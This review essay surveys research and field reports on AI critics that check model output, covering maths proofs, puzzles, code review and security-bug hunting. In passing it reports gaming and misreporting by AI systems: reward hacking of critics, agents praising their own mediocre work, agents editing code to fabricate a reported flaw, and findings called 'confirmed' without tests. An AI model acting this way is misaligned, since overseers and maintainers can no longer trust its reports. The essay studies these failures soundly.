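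The comparison can't show that combining the two roles makes a better critic. Xu and colleagues trained their model on its own solutions, while the others were trained on different material and usually judged longer steps. The combined model also scored lower than the best separate critic on two of the five sets of problems. GPT-5-mini labeled which steps were right, and Xu and colleagues trained their model only once, so the small overall difference could easily be noise.

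*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler arrangement, in which a model solves a problem, checks its answer, and revises only if it finds the answer wrong. Training rewards both right answers and correct verdicts, using an answer key. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 62.2% on competition maths at the first attempt and 65.2% after revision. A similar model trained to revise every answer without checking it went from 62.1% to 64.0%, so deciding when to revise added a little over one point.

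Learning to criticise can also make a model better at producing answers. In an experiment from *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model trained only to judge its own solutions averaged 21.7% accuracy on six sets of maths problems, compared with 20.2% for a model trained only to solve problems. The model trained to judge also wrote solutions about a quarter shorter.

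In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), Wang, Song and colleagues controlled for the amount of training data. They had a model criticise its own solutions, kept only the critiques that reached the right conclusion, and trained the model on them. They trained another copy on an equal number of its own correct solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% on four tests before training, 59.1% after training on solutions, and 61.7% after training on critiques. For the other three models tested, training on critiques raised the average by about one point more than training on solutions did.

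Wang and colleagues also report that the model's reflection became more effective. They measure this by the share of reflective remarks that appear in correct answers. That share would rise whenever the model solved more problems, even if the remarks had no effect. The accuracy scores are better evidence that the training helped.

### Separate and shared critics

Many of these critics were closely related to their generators. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same model, Xi and colleagues used the same base model for both roles, and Kim and colleagues' critic began as a copy of the generator. Their gains over untrained critics are therefore weak evidence on whether independence helps, because training accounted for most of the difference between the critics. The single-model experiments also show large gains in catching errors without a separate critic.

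A direct test would compare a separate critic with a model that both generates and critiques, each trained for the same task. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) reports such a comparison for a method in which a critic helps a model learn from experts' answers instead of an answer key. Performance improved when one model played both roles. The researchers suggest that the two tasks may benefit from shared knowledge. To keep the critic from forgetting faults it had learned to spot, they drew half its training examples from the generator's earlier attempts.

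*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) argues that separating the critic from the generator leaves more room for reward hacking, in which the generator learns to win the critic's approval without doing better work. Training can change a separate generator in any way that exploits the critic's weaknesses, while the critic stays the same. If the two share most of their parameters, many of those changes also alter the critic's judgements, and the critic's own training counteracts them. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the possible gain from reward hacking grows with the number of parameters that training can change without affecting the critic.

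The proof covers only small changes and assumes that the directions in which training could exploit the critic are random. Real training may push persistently towards whatever the critic overlooks. The argument also requires something outside the model to keep the critic accurate, such as the planning program whose results train the critic in that system. Essays and designs have no such check, so a model that serves as both generator and critic could earn more approval by becoming a more lenient critic. Using a separate critic with fixed parameters would prevent this.

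## Experiments that check the criticism against evidence

Training that rewards a critic only for correct verdicts will reward it even when its reasons are made up. Anyone who used those reasons to repair a flawed proof could change a sound step and leave the real gap.

### Judging the critic's reasons

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with this problem when it trained a critic of mathematical proofs. The critic lists the faults it finds in a proof, then gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal error. At first its reward was

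F × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s′ is the critic's score, s is a mathematician's score for the same proof, and F is 1 if the report follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. If both scores are 0, the critic gets the full reward, whatever faults it lists.

The researchers therefore added meta-verification, a second judgement of whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians rated a sample of the critic's reports, and the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to give similar ratings. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's rating M:

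F × (1 − |s′ − s|) × M.

If the critic correctly scores a proof 0 but cites an invented fault, it now gets no reward, provided the meta-verifier detects that the fault is invented. It can still get a reward of 0.5 for scoring the same proof 0.5 if the faults it lists are real.

The average quality of the critic's reports on proofs held back from training rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its scores stayed as accurate as before, so a test of the scores alone would have shown no improvement. However, the meta-verifier that measured report quality also supplied the training reward, so the critic may partly have learned to write reports that this model rates highly.

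Shao and colleagues also asked the generator to write a proof and analyse it in the same response. It tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They then trained the generator with the reward

F × (0.76P + 0.24A),

where P is the critic's score for the proof and A is the generator's reward for its analysis, which again depends on both an accurate score and real faults. A generator that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains what is wrong with it earns 0.24, and one that claims the same proof is correct earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate analysis earns 1.

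After this training, the generator's proofs improved as it revised them in response to its own analyses, and the proof it chose as the best of 32 attempts at a problem was better than the average attempt. The separate critic graded the proofs in both tests. Human experts graded the system's competition entries, including one that scored 118 out of 120 on a university mathematics competition, but those entries came from a much larger search, so their scores don't show how much meta-verification contributed. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that largely copied DeepSeek's rewards but left out the one for self-analysis. That system still reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

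Newer models still reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models judge 888 proofs in which experts had marked the errors. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts' analysis. The gap between these two rates averaged 12.3 percentage points across the models.

Kong and colleagues also trained two critics, one rewarded only for its verdicts and the other for its reasons as well. The critic rewarded only for verdicts rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs and the other rejected 72.1%, with about the same rate of false alarms. The test used only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs. Their meta-verifier had a firmer basis for its judgments than DeepSeek's, because it could compare each report with an expert's written analysis of the same proof.

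Without such an analysis, meta-verification only adds another judgement, and the second model may miss the same errors as the first. Moshkov and colleagues collected 24 judgements of each proof from three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron model. One proof got full marks in all 24, although a counterexample refutes its conclusion. A separate jury, made up of one model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave that proof 0, so other models could detect the error. But the jury also scored the system's olympiad entry too high. Like the system's own critics, it gave the entry about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30.

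Requiring more favourable judgements before accepting a proof mostly reduces the number of wrong proofs accepted by rejecting more right ones. On 300 proofs that the jury had graded, a rule requiring all 16 of a panel's judgements to be favourable accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs but rejected 81.3% of the right ones. A rule requiring at least 12 accepted 25.4% of the wrong proofs and rejected 30.9% of the right ones. A counterexample is more useful than another judgement, because anyone can work through it and see that the proof's conclusion is false.

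### Search results and program runs

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to give critics outside facts. ChatGPT answered general-knowledge questions, then searched Google for evidence about its answer. It read a short extract from the top result, criticised its answer and revised it, for up to three rounds. In a control version, it wrote the "evidence" from memory.

Across three sets of questions, checking the answers raised their average overlap with the correct answers by 7.7 points with the search engine and 2.3 points without it. An older OpenAI model gained 5.6 points with search and nothing without it. The search results gave the models new information as well as a way to check answers, so the researchers also tested a method that searches while working out its first answer. With ChatGPT, that method scored about 8 points lower than answering from memory and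 then checking.

The benefit of running code was smaller. ChatGPT wrote short programs to solve mathematical word problems, and a Python interpreter returned each program's result and any error message. Criticism with this feedback raised accuracy by an average of 7.0 points across three sets of problems, compared with 5.5 without it. A program based on a misreading of the question can run without errors and return a plausible number, so running it won't expose the mistake unless someone knows the correct answer.

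### A model and a rule checker on the same puzzles

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses four tasks to compare GPT-4's self-critique with a sound checker, a program that never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours a set of points so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange piles of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same kind of problem with unrelated words.

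GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to solve each of 100 problems. The researchers varied how much feedback the checker gave after a wrong answer. In the last version, GPT-4 received only the original question each time, with no feedback or record of earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an answer.

| Share solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
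| First answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 criticises itself | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Checker reports only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Checker reports the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Checker reports all errors | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Checker gives no feedback | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 rejected right answers. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing connections that did not exist. It accepted only 6.5% of the wrong colourings. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

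Most of the checker's benefit came from recognising right answers. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback made very little difference. That is true of three tasks, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. Knowing which move is impossible may be enough to repair a plan from that point, whereas in graph colouring, fixing two connected points that are both red may require recolouring much of the graph.

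Huang and colleagues criticised similar results, in which researchers used an answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. The checker here applies the rules of the puzzle and doesn't need the answer, so an ordinary user could run it too. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models would make far fewer of these mistakes, but a newer critic would still have no advantage over a checker that makes none.

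### Asking a reviewer to explain and fix

Most programs have no complete checker. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that asking LLM reviewers for reasons increased false alarms, although developers often do this in the hope of more careful verdicts. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the written requirements for more than 700 short programming tasks, with a correct and a buggy program for each. One prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement. Another also asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

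On one set of tasks, GPT-4o's false alarms rose from 26.2% to 73.2% with the longer prompt, while its missed bugs fell from 2.4% to zero. Nearly half of the explanations for false alarms were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the objection was that the program didn't do something it wasn't required to do.

The longer prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so unless the model reasons beforehand, writing the explanation can't make the verdict more careful. However, asking for a fix may suggest to the model that something needs fixing.

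Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and found faults in the test material. The tests for the largest set of tasks each contained three assertions, which are lines that stop a program if its result is wrong, but the published code defined these assertions without running them. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 of the 533 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, all the buggy programs failed, and so did 26 of the 533 supposedly correct ones.

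Jin and Chen classified programs as correct or buggy by their labels, so the idle tests didn't directly change their counts, but working tests would have exposed some wrong labels. Farrag audited the labels with stronger tests, then searched for inputs that made the remaining "correct" programs fail, and found 79 more defective ones. In 29 of 39 cases confirmed in one round of checks, a reviewing model had rejected the program and named the actual defect. Some "buggy" labels were also wrong. Twenty-eight programs with that label differed from apparently correct ones only in indentation, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore.

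The table shows both kinds of error as the labels improved. The first figure in each pair is for a verdict alone, and the second is for a verdict with an explanation and fix. The last two rows also include Java versions of some tasks.

| Models and labels | Missed bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 11.5%, 7.9% | 41.9%, 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 6.8%, 5.6% | 14.9%, 20.3% |
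| Newer models, audited labels | 1.0%, 0.8% | 10.6%, 16.0% |
| Newer models, corrected labels | 1.0%, 0.8% | 3.7%, 5.9% |

The effect that Jin and Chen reported is therefore real but much smaller in newer models. With the corrected labels, asking for an explanation and fix raised the false-alarm rate by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.2). These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected, and any accepted program with an undiscovered defect would still count as a correct acceptance. The rates rise to 5.0% and 8.7% if programs that fail only at a numeric limit, such as an integer too large for the language to store, are counted as correct.

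The longer prompt raises more false alarms, but it also gives the programmer a proposed fix to check. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests for that task, and 85.1% passed on the two strongest sets of tests. Fixes for programs that were already correct failed more often. After Farrag removed the programs known to be defective, 35 of 121 such fixes failed the tests or did not run. If one program in ten is buggy, about a third of the rejections under the longer prompt would be false alarms, because correct programs are much more common.

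### Showing test results to the reviewer

Farrag also tested whether evidence would improve the reviewers' verdicts. Requirements for programming tasks often include examples, such as an input and its expected result. Farrag ran each program on these examples and showed the reviewer the actual result, the expected result and whether they matched. The reviewer then gave a verdict, an explanation and a fix as before.

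With the audited labels, the evidence reduced false alarms by 1.5 percentage points (0.4 to 2.7) and missed bugs by 0.5 points (0.1 to 0.8). With the corrected labels, false alarms fell by 0.4 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 0.5. The reduction in false alarms under the audited labels may therefore have come mostly from reviewers accepting more of the defective programs that the audit still counted as correct.

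The examples probably helped so little because they seldom tested the reviewer's objection. For example, seeing a program succeed on 3 and 5 doesn't test the claim that it fails on negative numbers. The reviewers also already caught about 99% of bugs, so the examples could do little to reduce the number missed.

Letting a reviewer run code doesn't guarantee a relevant test either. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI's Codex agent reviewed 300 programs and could run Python. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of these it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the original program in one review. A successful run showed that the fix worked, but not whether the original program was wrong. The agent missed no bugs, but it rejected 26 of 143 programs labelled correct, a higher rate than the average for the six models without tools. Because the agent was a different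 model from those six and the test used the audited labels, the comparison can't show that running code caused the extra rejections.

### Testing the criticism itself

Jin and Chen tried a more direct evidence check, which uses the reviewer's proposed fix to test its objection. When a reviewer rejects a program, a filter runs both the program and the fix on the available tests and on extra inputs written by another model. The filter overturns the rejection if both versions give the same results on everything, or if the fix fails where the original works. The rejection stands if the original fails and the fix works.

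In their experiment, the filter cut the average false alarm rate on one set of tasks from 54.8% to 16.3%. The rate of missed bugs rose by one or two percentage points for four of the five models, because the filter cleared some buggy programs that passed all the tests.

Farrag reran the filter on the newer models' reviews of Python programs, this time with all the tests working. It overturned 62 of 195 rejections of programs labelled correct, and missed bugs rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. But many of those 195 rejections were justified. In 82 cases the program and the fix gave different results on some input. Farrag compared these results with the written requirements and found that the fix's result matched in 57 cases and the original program's in 2. The others were unclear or used inputs that the requirement didn't allow.

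The filter overturned 30 of the 58 rejections for which Farrag found no defect in the program. This effect is far larger than that of showing reviewers the results of the examples, probably because the filter tests the change the reviewer asked for. However, the 58 rejections involved only 29 programs, and Farrag selected them after seeing the results.

Test quality also affected the filter, which wrongly cleared 19 buggy programs with the faulty tests that never ran and 11 with working tests. A test can also have the wrong expected result. One task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and its example gives 4 as the correct output for an input of 5. But 4 factorial is 24, which isn't divisible by 5, so a critic is right to object to any program that passes this test.

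### Faults that a check cannot reach

A check can work as intended and still miss a fault it wasn't designed to find. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) planted errors in short scientific reports and compared two ways of finding them. In the first, a program traced each number in a report back to the results file and the log of the calculation. In the second, a model from a different developer than the report's generator read the same material, along with the program's findings.

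The program flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their sources, but none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The model flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason. In one report, it worked out from the code that a quantity given as 1,000 should be 1. Rerunning the calculation was a stronger check than tracing the numbers and missed only four faults, all in results close to zero.

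The program raised no false alarms, but the model flagged 12 of 74 reports that Dong had meant to be free of errors. Dong read all 12 objections and found that 8 identified real mistakes in how the reports had been prepared. As in Farrag's study, some apparent false alarms were therefore errors in the answer key.

In another test, on tables of scientific data, a set of rules found 92 of 140 planted faults and the model found 65. Together they found 112, so each caught some that the other missed. In one table, where a value had been converted to another unit, the model flagged that three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometres. The model found none of the faults in the 40 tables with duplicated rows or a shuffled column, which can only be found by comparing many rows.

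Some criticisms of programs can't be tested because nobody has specified what the program should do. In Dong's test of general-purpose code, repeated reviews by three groups of models all missed the same 57 faulty programs. Two models later judged that in 44 of these, the written specification didn't determine the result that the hidden tests required. A critic could reasonably object to the behaviour the tests required or to the program's actual behaviour, and running the program would only confirm what it does.

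Criticisms of tone are harder still to test. Stechly and colleagues left out tasks such as creative writing because those tasks have no formal standard of correctness. Gou and colleagues tried to supply a standard for offensive language with Perspective, an automatic service that scores text for insults, profanity and similar features. When ChatGPT revised its text in response to these scores, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic fell from 19.2% to 4.0%. When it revised without the scores, the chance rose to 22.3%. Because Perspective also measured the result, the experiment shows that ChatGPT could lower a Perspective score, but not whether people would have found the text less offensive.

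People can sometimes test part of such a criticism. If a reviewer calls an email condescending, the sender can ask the recipients whether they felt patronised, though they may disagree. If a reviewer calls medical advice irresponsible because the dose is too high, anyone can check the dose in a reference book, but not whether an assistant should give doses to strangers at all. Developers can use a written principle to tell the critic which answer they prefer, as in constitutional self-critique, but someone who rejects the principle has no reason to accept the criticism.

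## Reports from critics in practical use

People who review real software have no list of planted faults to check findings against, and every false alarm takes up somebody's time. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. Language models proposed about 171 possible security flaws. Reviewers told to refute them removed about 135, or 79%, before Agarwal reported any to the software's maintainers.

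### Ten reviewers and one test

In Agarwal's final procedure, one agent argues that a flaw is real, while two critics who see the claim but not the argument for it try to refute it. If the claim survives, two agents argue for it and three against, each with a different amount of background. The claim then goes through a practical test, and finally a critic from another model family reviews it, given only a short summary.

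This last critic made about 5 of the 135 removals, which is nearly 4%, though Agarwal gives the figure as 3%. The share is small partly because the other reviewers had already removed most of the false candidates, so a critic from another family might have removed many more if it had gone first. In one project, OpenAI's Codex also found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude reviewers had approved.

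A high removal rate is easy to achieve, since a reviewer that rejects everything removes 100%. Outsiders' acceptance of some of the surviving findings is better evidence. Four received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, though one was still under embargo when Agarwal wrote, and maintainers merged eight other security fixes. But about 36 candidates survived and the paper lists only about 13 security outcomes, so the share of survivors that were real is unknown.

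Ten agents reviewed a suspected flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and all agreed it was real. The flaw would have let an attacker learn about an encrypted message by sending altered copies and watching how the software responded. A new session then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The responses the attacker would have needed to tell apart were identical, so the flaw did not exist.

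The reviewers all assumed that if a message passed an early format check, the software must have recovered the right key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message that passes the check produces a wrong key, and a later check rejects it in the same way as a badly formatted message. Because all ten reviewers shared this assumption, they were little better than one. The session that ran the test also had a fresh context, but anyone running the same test could have got the same result.

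Agarwal made testing compulsory after this, but tests can also mislead. In another library, a test program seemed to confirm a leak but had only detected the result of its own calculation.

Reviewers can also unanimously reject a real flaw. In lcms2, a colour-management library, they dismissed one on the grounds that an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes to trigger it. Agarwal then had an agent look for other ways to trigger the flaw, and it found that 4.8 kilobytes was enough. The flaw is now in the CVE catalogue. Agarwal did not measure how many other real flaws the reviewers rejected.

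One person with expertise in the field ran the whole campaign, and nobody has independently repeated it. Agarwal added rules as things went wrong and wrote down the final procedure afterwards, so the early successes can't be attributed to it. In the two projects where the procedure was largely settled, reviewers removed a similar share of candidates, 25 of 30.

Agarwal never tested the process with one stage left out, and the estimates for each stage don't quite add up. The two rounds of argument are credited with about 134 of the 135 removals and the last critic with 5, which together exceed the total. Agarwal's case for fresh contexts also relies partly on Song's original result, which Song has since revised to a difference that chance could easily produce.

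### Separate reviewers at technology companies

Companies that use AI reviewers daily have far more data, though several sell the tools they describe. An engineer at Anthropic, which sells access to Claude, built a system in which one Claude agent plans an application, another writes it and a third evaluates it. The engineer added the evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was obviously mediocre.

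Separating the roles did not eliminate this leniency. Early versions of the evaluator found real problems but classed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgements seemed reasonable. Tuning the evaluator this way was still much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

The evaluator also collects evidence by clicking through the running program in a browser. Before each part of the work, the two agents agree on what to test, and one part of a program for making games had 27 criteria. When a single agent built this program, the game didn't respond to the controls, while the three-agent version was playable. The three-agent version cost about $200 instead of $9, over 20 times as much, according to Nextpoint's *Article Review*. However, this was one comparison, and the three-agent version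 also had a planner and divided the work into ten stages, so the evaluator may not explain most of the improvement.

With a newer Claude model, the engineer found that the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the generator could already do reliably, but was still useful on harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator detected that the record button didn't record anything.

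More systematic figures are available for AI reviewers that comment on programmers' daily work. Trębacz and colleagues counted how often programmers changed their code in response to OpenAI's reviewer. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that look for bugs and then check the findings to remove false alarms. In Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), up to seven specialised agents review a change, and a coordinating agent drops duplicates and doubtful findings. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their reviewers. Cloudflare built its own for internal use but sells some of the services that the reviewer runs on.

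| Reviewer | How people responded | Average cost of a review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 52.7% of comments led to a code change | not reported |
| Anthropic | Under 1% of findings marked incorrect | $15–25 |
| Cloudflare | Staff overrode the reviewer on 0.6% of changes | $1.19 |

These measures are not comparable. An ignored comment counts against OpenAI's reviewer, but it counts against Anthropic's only if the programmer marks it as wrong. Cloudflare's override forces approval of a change, but its reviewer already approves most changes with minor problems, so staff could find many of the reviewer's suggestions useless without ever needing the override.

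Even a code change is imperfect evidence that a comment was right, because authors often make the change with Codex's help. Comments led to further changes 46% of the time on code written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or that people are less willing to revise code they didn't write.

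The price and duration of a review also affect where a company can use it. InfoQ (2026) reports that some developers doubted whether Anthropic's price and 20-minute reviews would suit teams that make many changes. Cloudflare's median review takes less than four minutes, and the company uses fewer agents and a cheaper coordinator for small changes. Its first attempt, which used a single general prompt, reported syntax errors that didn't exist and suggested adding error handling to functions that already had it. Telling the agents what not to report proved especially useful.

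Cloudflare uses a stricter arrangement for security flaws, described in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). A separate agent tries to disprove each finding and can't report any of its own. A different model later judges the findings that survive. Every confirmed finding needs a test that works on the original code, because agents had sometimes edited the code to create the flaw they reported. Of 20,799 candidates, about 12,057 survived the first system. The rest weren't all false alarms, since they included duplicates and findings that someone still had to reproduce by hand.

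### Maintainers and machine-written reports

A company can adjust its own reviewer, but open-source maintainers also receive reports from reviewers they don't control. The curl project, whose data transfer program runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on 31 January, in "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". By then, according to Agarwal, fewer than 5% of the reports described real vulnerabilities. Language models had made plausible reports easy to write, but maintainers still had to check them.

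The reports soon improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg writes that junk reports are no longer a problem, although nearly all reporters now use AI. About 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, and more of the rest than before identified ordinary bugs. The project had stopped paying for reports and changed where it accepted them, and the models had also improved, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. In a later post, *ignore the slop*, Stenberg adds that many reports now include a program that maintainers can run to reproduce the problem.

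The reports got better, but they also arrived about twice as often as in 2025, so the work did not decrease. If 100 reports with 5 real vulnerabilities become 200 with 31, the number that aren't vulnerabilities rises from 95 to 169. Each real one also takes time to patch and explain publicly. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports and thought he might soon have to cut his hours.

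A model can also be too quick to call a finding confirmed. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it to scan curl, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) recounts that the security team examined them for hours and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. According to the report, the model had rechecked each finding by rereading the source code, which is a second judgement and not a test. However, the report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

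Five findings are too few to judge the model by. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical in severity. Security firms independently checked nearly all of them, and Anthropic checked the rest. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as severe as the model's rating implied. Anthropic sells related security tools, and it doesn't explain how it chose these flaws from the 6,202 with such ratings. Agarwal's reviewers also lowered the severity in 8 of 9 cases. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

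Maintainers of the Linux kernel disagree about Sashiko, an AI reviewer that comments on proposed changes. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Andrew Morton wanted to require authors to respond to its comments, but Lorenzo Stoakes and others objected. Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (bexelbie, 2026) reports that Stoakes replied that this was the share of reviews that found a real bug, not the share of comments that were correct.

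The share of findings that are correct could be much lower than the share of reviews with a correct finding. The reviews that bexelbie analysed averaged about 2.3 findings each, so if 60% of reviews had exactly one correct finding and the rest had none, only about 26% of findings would be correct. Nearly one review in five also described bugs that existed before the author's change. Still, pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, says that most of the developers he had discussed it with found the false-alarm rate acceptable.

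### The errors nobody reports

Field reports can show whether people will keep using a critic, which a benchmark can't. According to OpenAI, engineers at the software company Datadog often ignored earlier AI reviewers because the comments were shallow or noisy. Datadog then tried OpenAI's own reviewer. A critic that finds most planted bugs won't help a team that has stopped reading its comments. Field reports also cover the work that people outside the experiment do to check findings and fix faults.

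Reports from practical use rarely reveal missed errors, because people respond only to the comments a reviewer makes. A lack of comments doesn't show that the code is sound. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accept more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, and they warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. Cloudflare doesn't claim to know how many flaws its security system misses, since nobody has a complete list. But it reports that one run of an early version found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, so that run missed about half of all the bugs or more.

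Bugs found later reveal more of these misses. Roman Gushchin, who announced Sashiko, tested it on 1,000 recent kernel bugs. In a statement quoted in LWN's *The Sashiko patch-review system*, he says that it found 53% of them and that human reviewers had missed them all. The comparison is unfair to the human reviewers because the sample contains only bugs they missed, which leaves out any that they caught and Sashiko would have missed.

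Datadog tested Codex on changes that had caused failures in its own service. Its engineers judged that Codex's comments would have made a difference in about 22% of cases, according to 3L3C's *AI Code Review at Scale*. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so they may have given Codex credit for warnings that would have meant little to them at the time.

Counting failures after release can also make a reviewer look better than it is. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that changes approved by Meta's automatic system, RADAR, caused failures in live services at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But RADAR approves only changes it classifies as low-risk, which should cause fewer failures even if its review finds nothing. To measure the review's effect, Meta would have to compare similar low-risk changes with and without it.
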